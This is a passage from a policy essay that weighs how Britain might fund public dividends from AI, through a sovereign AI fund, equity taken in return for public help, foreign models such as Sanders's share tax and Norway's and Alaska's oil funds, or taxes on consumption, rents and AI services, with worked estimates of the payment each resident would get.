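Powell and Jung would spend the fund's returns on dividends and help for displaced workers. They cite the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the view that a public stake works as insurance. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the two economists ask how governments could raise money if machines could do nearly all valuable work.

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Suppose a government can collect at most half of what workers earn. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, it can raise up to 30 per cent of national income this way. If AI cuts the wage share to 10 per cent, the limit falls to 5 per cent, just when more people need help.

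Shares in AI companies should become very valuable if AI replaces a lot of workers. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but most people will still have jobs and the government will still have its tax revenue.

But this works only if the public owns the companies whose AI replaces the workers, so the existing fund's small stakes in British start-ups provide little insurance.

An earlier IPPR paper, *Our Common Wealth*, was more ambitious. It proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund that would turn part of the country's private and corporate wealth into public wealth and pay a dividend to all young people. Powell and Jung build on that idea but start from a £500 million venture fund, and they don't explain how it would grow large enough to matter.

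### Shares in return for public help

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, would expand the fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped a company succeed. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne (2026) argues that private investors will not create AI fortunes alone, because the state will provide grid connections, planning permission, research money and contracts worth billions of pounds.

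Byrne's best example is probably electricity. He reports that Britain has at least 500 data centres and that another 315 projects had applied for grid connections by July 2026, though some applications may be speculative or duplicates. Companies like Microsoft are being offered connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose opening three years earlier would earn a developer an extra £90 million. The government could speed up the connection in return for shares worth £30 million, and both would be better off.

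The state would not have to borrow to buy these shares, and it could bargain with American companies as well as British ones. But if developers could move up the queue by offering shares, a housing estate or a factory might have to wait longer for a connection. The government would also have to choose carefully which company it took shares in, because an American firm could own its British data centre through a subsidiary that earned a modest rent, while the parent kept the profits from AI.

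An article in LabourList (2026), a news site for Labour supporters, proposes a National Data Wealth Fund. The government would license public data instead of selling it, and the fund would invest the royalties and hold any shares companies gave in return. The most valuable data would probably be the National Health Service's records, which cover almost the whole population from birth to death.

The article compares data with oil and points out that using data does not use it up. That is an advantage, but it also makes data harder to charge for. An AI company may be able to get similar data from another country, and once a model has learned from a dataset, the government cannot easily take the information back. The government could charge most for records that nobody else has.

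Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests asking companies that use public supercomputers for a modest equity contribution. This would be the easiest of these ideas to add to the existing fund, which gives start-ups up to a million hours of computing time without taking shares in return. If that time would cost £2 an hour elsewhere, a million hours are worth £2 million, and the government could reasonably ask a start-up valued at £50 million for 4 per cent of its shares.

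### The American proposals

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-off tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares and equal to half of their stock. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). A company such as Google would first have to separate its AI business from the rest.

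Senator Bernie Sanders's office expects the fund proposed in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* to initially pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. That would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. A seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that it thought would harm the public.

A critical blogger, Cameron (2026), points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay very small dividends because they prefer to reinvest their profits. The fund would therefore have to sell shares to pay the public, and it would lose votes with each sale. Cameron concludes that the government cannot keep both the money and the control. This is a little too strong, because a fund that started with a 50 per cent stake and sold a twentieth of its remaining shares every year would still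 hold about 30 per cent after ten years.

Cameron's more serious objection is that Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors would pay much less for companies whose largest shareholder intended to do that. The fund might therefore never be worth anything like $7 trillion.

Korinek and Lockwood's theory helps explain the appeal of a one-off tax. A surprise tax on existing wealth cannot discourage people from creating that wealth, so in theory it does less damage than an expected annual tax on companies' ordinary investment returns. But Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical because investors would then worry about the next surprise. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill under the US constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

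OpenAI has suggested a much smaller plan, in which it and other large AI companies would each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. Cameron notes a later report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately rejected the plan. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June. Five per cent of $850 billion is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, each person would get $5 a year from OpenAI's shares.

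President Trump has also talked about a public stake but had published no details by July. Senator Mark Kelly would ask technology firms for money instead of shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his proposed AI Horizon Fund, which would spend the firms' contributions on workers, infrastructure and reducing environmental damage.

Britain would gain little by copying Sanders's plan. Darling writes that the country's lack of domestic capabilities means "we can't even begin" to have the American debate about ownership. Fractile has the highest publicly known valuation of any British company in the Sovereign AI Fund, at a little over £5 billion in November. If the government took half of the company and paid out an annual 4 per cent of the stake's value, each British resident would get about £1.45 a year.

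### How much the British fund could pay

IPPR has not estimated the size of its dividend, so the sums here are the author's arithmetic. The fund's original £500 million and October's extra £60 million make £560 million, or about £8 for each of Britain's 69 million residents. A fund that paid this out would have nothing left, so suppose it invested the money and paid out only a small part each year:

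1. The £560 million grows tenfold, to £5.6 billion.
2. The fund pays out 4 per cent of this each year, or £224 million.
3. Each resident receives about £3.25 a year.

The payment would be so small that sending someone a letter about it would cost a good part of the amount. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly payment for each person |
|---|---|
| £560 million grows tenfold and pays 4 per cent | £3.25 |
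| Only £278 million goes into shares | £1.61 |
| £640 million goes into shares | £3.71 |
| The fund grows by two-thirds | 54p |
| The fund grows a hundredfold | £32 |
| The fund pays out 3 per cent | £2.43 |
| The fund pays out 5 per cent | £4.06 |
| Only the 55 million or so adults are paid | £4.07 |

The £278 million is a rough estimate of what the fund can spend on shares, because much of its budget pays for research and development. The £640 million figure applies if all the money in the budget announcement also goes into shares.

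Growth makes the largest difference. Tenfold growth is very optimistic, since few single venture investments achieve it, let alone a whole fund. The two-thirds growth in the table comes from the imaginary fund of 50 start-ups described earlier. At 8 per cent a year, tenfold growth takes 30 years. Even if it took only 20 years, and prices rose by 2 per cent a year, £3.25 would then buy what about £2.20 buys now.

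Ministers could increase the payment by raising the payout rate, but the fund would then have less left to grow. If it earned 5 per cent a year and paid out 10 per cent, it would lose half its value in about 12 years.

Korinek and Lockwood study a similar trade-off in a future where an AI system owns all the capital and humans live by taxing it. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent. The more people care about the future, the less they should take now, leaving more capital to grow.

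A payment of £500 a year would make a real difference to many households. It would cost £34.5 billion a year, so a fund paying out 4 per cent a year would need about £860 billion, more than a quarter of Britain's yearly output. At 3 per cent the fund would need £1.15 trillion, and at 5 per cent it would need £690 billion. The existing £560 million would have to grow about 1,500-fold to reach £860 billion.

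The fund could pay each person more if it helped fewer people. The same £224 million could pay £2,240 each to 100,000 people who had lost their jobs, or about £250 to everyone who turned 25 that year. IPPR's proposed help for displaced workers is therefore a much better use of a small fund than a dividend for everyone, though it might do less to convince the rest of the country that they had a share in AI.

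### How Norway and Alaska did it

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest money from its oil industry. At the end of June 2026 it was worth 22,683 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) puts the fund's value at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian.

Norway's government spends the money it withdraws from the fund through its budget rather than paying citizens a dividend. It can withdraw up to 3 per cent of the fund each year, according to ConservativeHome, a British political website. At the fund's current size, that is roughly $11,700 per person.

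Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. The fund has collected part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and now holds $91 billion, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 per person in 2022. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 towards energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

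The payment is small for such a large fund. In 2025, a dividend of $1,000 cost the state $685.3 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund then held $83 billion, or about $121,000 per recipient, so the dividend came to less than 1 per cent of the fund's value. Most of the money withdrawn from the fund goes to the state government and pays for 50 to 60 per cent of its operations.

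If a British fund ever earned billions, the government would probably face the same choice between paying a dividend and spending the money on hospitals and pensions. The dividend would be £500 only if the whole payout went to citizens.

Alaska's dividend is also less secure than its long history suggests. Since 2017, the state legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger payments in election years. Adjusted for inflation, the basic $1,000 payment in 2025 was the lowest since the dividend began, according to Juneau Independent (2026). The basic payment stayed at $1,000 in 2026, and unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war funded an additional $200.

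RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of ownership, argues that a stake is more reliable than a tax-funded payment because politicians will find the stake harder to take away. Judging by Alaska, this depends on who holds the shares. The government would have to confiscate shares that citizens owned personally, but lawmakers can cut a public fund's payments without touching its shares.

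Norway and Alaska differ from Britain most in how they got their money. Oil companies had to pay to use oil fields they could not move, and both governments had that revenue before they had to choose an investment. Britain is using taxpayers' money to buy shares in young companies that can fail, move abroad or sell themselves to a foreign rival.

Britain also runs a budget deficit, so in practice it would have to borrow to build a large fund quickly. If it borrowed £100 billion at 5 per cent interest and earned 7 per cent on its investments, it would have £2 billion a year left after paying the interest, or £29 for each resident. If the investments earned only 4 per cent, taxpayers would lose £1 billion a year.

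Byrne and LabourList say Britain should not repeat its mistake with North Sea oil. British governments spent much of the revenue on tax cuts, according to City St George's, a London university, while Norway saved its own. ConservativeHome says a British oil fund could plausibly have been worth £1 trillion today, although LabourList says only "hundreds of billions". Even a £1 trillion fund would pay each person £435 a year at Norway's 3 per cent withdrawal rate.

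The lesson of the North Sea is therefore mostly about saving a windfall when one arrives. Britain has not yet received one from AI.

### Would the government go easy on companies it owned?

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money when its rules reduce their profits. Suppose a public fund owned £20 billion of shares in a frontier company, and safety inspectors wanted to delay the company's next model. If the delay cut the share price by a tenth, the public would lose £2 billion. A chancellor counting on that money might press the inspectors to allow the release.

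This risk is small in Britain for now because the fund's stakes are too small to affect the budget. It would become serious if the fund grew large enough to pay a useful dividend, and voters who received the dividend might also object to strict rules.

The usual answer is to stop politicians from controlling the shares. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any state stake should be "structurally passive", so that the government could neither control AI models' output nor protect the companies it part-owns from competition. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, recommends Canada's public pension fund as an example. The fund's board, rather than ministers, appoints its managers and sets its investment policy, and the government cannot change the rules without broad agreement from the provinces.

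These protections would help with individual decisions, but they cannot remove the government's motive to avoid strict AI laws. A chancellor who never speaks to the fund's managers still knows that such a law would reduce the fund's income next year. Owning shares in many kinds of company would help more. If the fund also owned shares in banks, shops and power companies, an AI-assisted cyber-attack could cost it more in those businesses than it gained from AI, which would give the government a financial reason to make AI safe.

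Sanders accepts the opposite risk, because he wants the public to use its votes. The Hoover Institution worries that politicians would press the fund to use those votes for their own purposes. It also thinks taking a half stake in the leading companies would discourage people from starting or funding new ones. That objection applies much less to Byrne's plan, since a company could refuse public help and keep all its shares.

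### Would the companies welcome it?

Zuckerman suspects that a public fund would suit the AI companies very well. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, when a Fortune article similarly argued that giving up a small stake beforehand would cost the company relatively little and earn it political goodwill while many people feared for their jobs.

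Americans might get only $5 a year each from 5 per cent of OpenAI, so the gift could cost the company little. If it persuaded Congress to drop one expensive safety requirement, the company might easily come out ahead.

The evidence that companies are trying to do this is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policy ideas that include public wealth funds. But according to Fortune, Trump's announcement surprised Anthropic, and a person close to the company said it was not discussing a stake with the administration. Altman also reportedly rejected OpenAI's own plan, so it is hard to know how much the company wanted it.

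RadicalxChange sees the companies' interest as an advantage, because a fair deal now could prevent a harsher crackdown later. This might well suit IPPR, which also wants to avoid blunt restrictions. But the deal works only if the public gets a fair price, and a company that offers 1 per cent of its shares to avoid strict rules knows much more than the government about what those shares are worth.

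A general law would reduce the danger of private bargains. For example, Parliament could set the same terms for every company that used a public supercomputer, and leave safety rules out of the agreement. The company would then be paying for computing time, and the government would owe it nothing on regulation.

### Profits made abroad

American firms will probably make the largest profits from AI. Britain cannot force them to hand over shares, but it can buy the shares, as any pension fund can.

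Norway already shares AI's gains through a public fund. The fund returned 9.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, and its chief executive particularly credited Asian technology stocks, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026). Norwegians gained from the AI boom without having to build a national AI champion. The fund earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments in those six months, while the government added 94 billion.

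A British fund could do something similar by tracking a global share index, buying shares in companies from many countries roughly in proportion to their size. It would have a large investment in AI without having to guess which companies will succeed. The Congressional Research Service calculates that eight large companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would normally join the big indexes only after selling shares to the public.

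This fits IPPR's insurance argument much better than the existing fund does. If an American company's AI put British accountants out of work, the company's shares would probably rise, and the British public would own some of them.

But an index fund would take a long time to pay people much. If £560 million grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would reach about £1.5 billion in 20 years. A 4 per cent payout would then give each person 86p a year. The fund would also do nothing to help British start-ups grow.

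Spreading the money across thousands of companies reduces the harm from any one failure, but not from a general crash. Norway's fund lost 636 billion kroner on its investments in the first three months of 2026 before recovering. The fund has around 70 per cent of its money in shares, and its managers, Norges Bank Investment Management, say in *Key figures* that they must be ready for "a significant decline" in value. A British government that invested heavily now would also be buying when American share prices are very high by historical standards.

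### Raising the money through tax

The government could also fund a dividend from taxes, without choosing any investments. Paying each person £500 would take £34.5 billion. A four-point rise in VAT, Britain's sales tax, would raise slightly more than that if each point brings in about £9 billion. The government could start paying within a year or two instead of waiting decades for a fund to grow.

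Many people would pay for much of their own dividend through higher prices. But poorer people would usually gain overall, because they spend less and so pay less tax, while everyone receives the same £500. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue if AI greatly reduces wages. They think public shareholdings could supplement those taxes but do not expect shareholdings to replace them as the main source.

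They also favour heavy taxes on economic rents, which are profits above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a company would build an AI system for a profit of £1 billion but earns £5 billion because it has no competitors. The government could in theory tax most of the extra £4 billion without stopping the project. In practice it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking a very large risk.

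Foreign ownership of AI makes its gains harder for Britain to tax. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Leonard Wossnig of University College London uses a computer model of an economy that pays foreign companies for its AI, and finds that ordinary taxes on company profits largely miss these payments. If a British insurer earns £100 million before paying an American company £40 million for AI, it owes British corporation tax on only the remaining £60 million. A 10 per cent tax on the payment as it leaves the country would raise another £4 million.

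Wossnig assumes that foreign owners' extra profit from AI equals about an eighth of the economy's output. In an economy of Britain's present size, that would be £375 billion a year, and a 10 per cent tax on it would cover the £500 dividend. But this estimate is for a heavily automated future and depends on the assumed profit. AI companies might also pass much of the tax on to their British customers.

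Several American proposals would tax AI by the token, the small piece of text that AI companies use to measure and price their models' work. Such a tax would work badly if token prices kept falling quickly. Wossnig cites a critic who says they have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a 1p tax on tokens that cost £2 this year would add only 0.5%, but next year the same tokens would cost 1p and the tax would double their price. A tax set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem.

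Britain already has a tax of that kind. The digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, and raises about £800 million a year, more than three times what the Sovereign AI Fund would pay out after growing tenfold. Extending the tax to AI services would be fairly simple to administer, but the United States has repeatedly objected to the existing tax and could respond with tariffs.

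Taxes and a public fund can also work together, as they did in Norway. In Wossnig's model, states that tax enough use their surpluses to build up public shareholdings, while a state that promises everyone an income without enough tax falls into growing debt. Britain would therefore still have to raise the money to put into a fund.

The government would have to put in about £18 billion a year to build an £860 billion fund in 25 years, assuming returns of 5 per cent a year after inflation. If it instead gave that money directly to residents, each would get around £260 a year from the start. The fund would eventually pay each resident £500 a year indefinitely, but people who are already losing work would have to wait until the 2050s for it.

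A smaller version would be easier to start. If the government invested the £800 million from the digital services tax in a global index fund every year, it would have about £38 billion after 25 years on the same assumptions. That could pay each resident about £22 a year. But the Treasury already spends the £800 million, so ministers would have to cut other spending or raise another tax.
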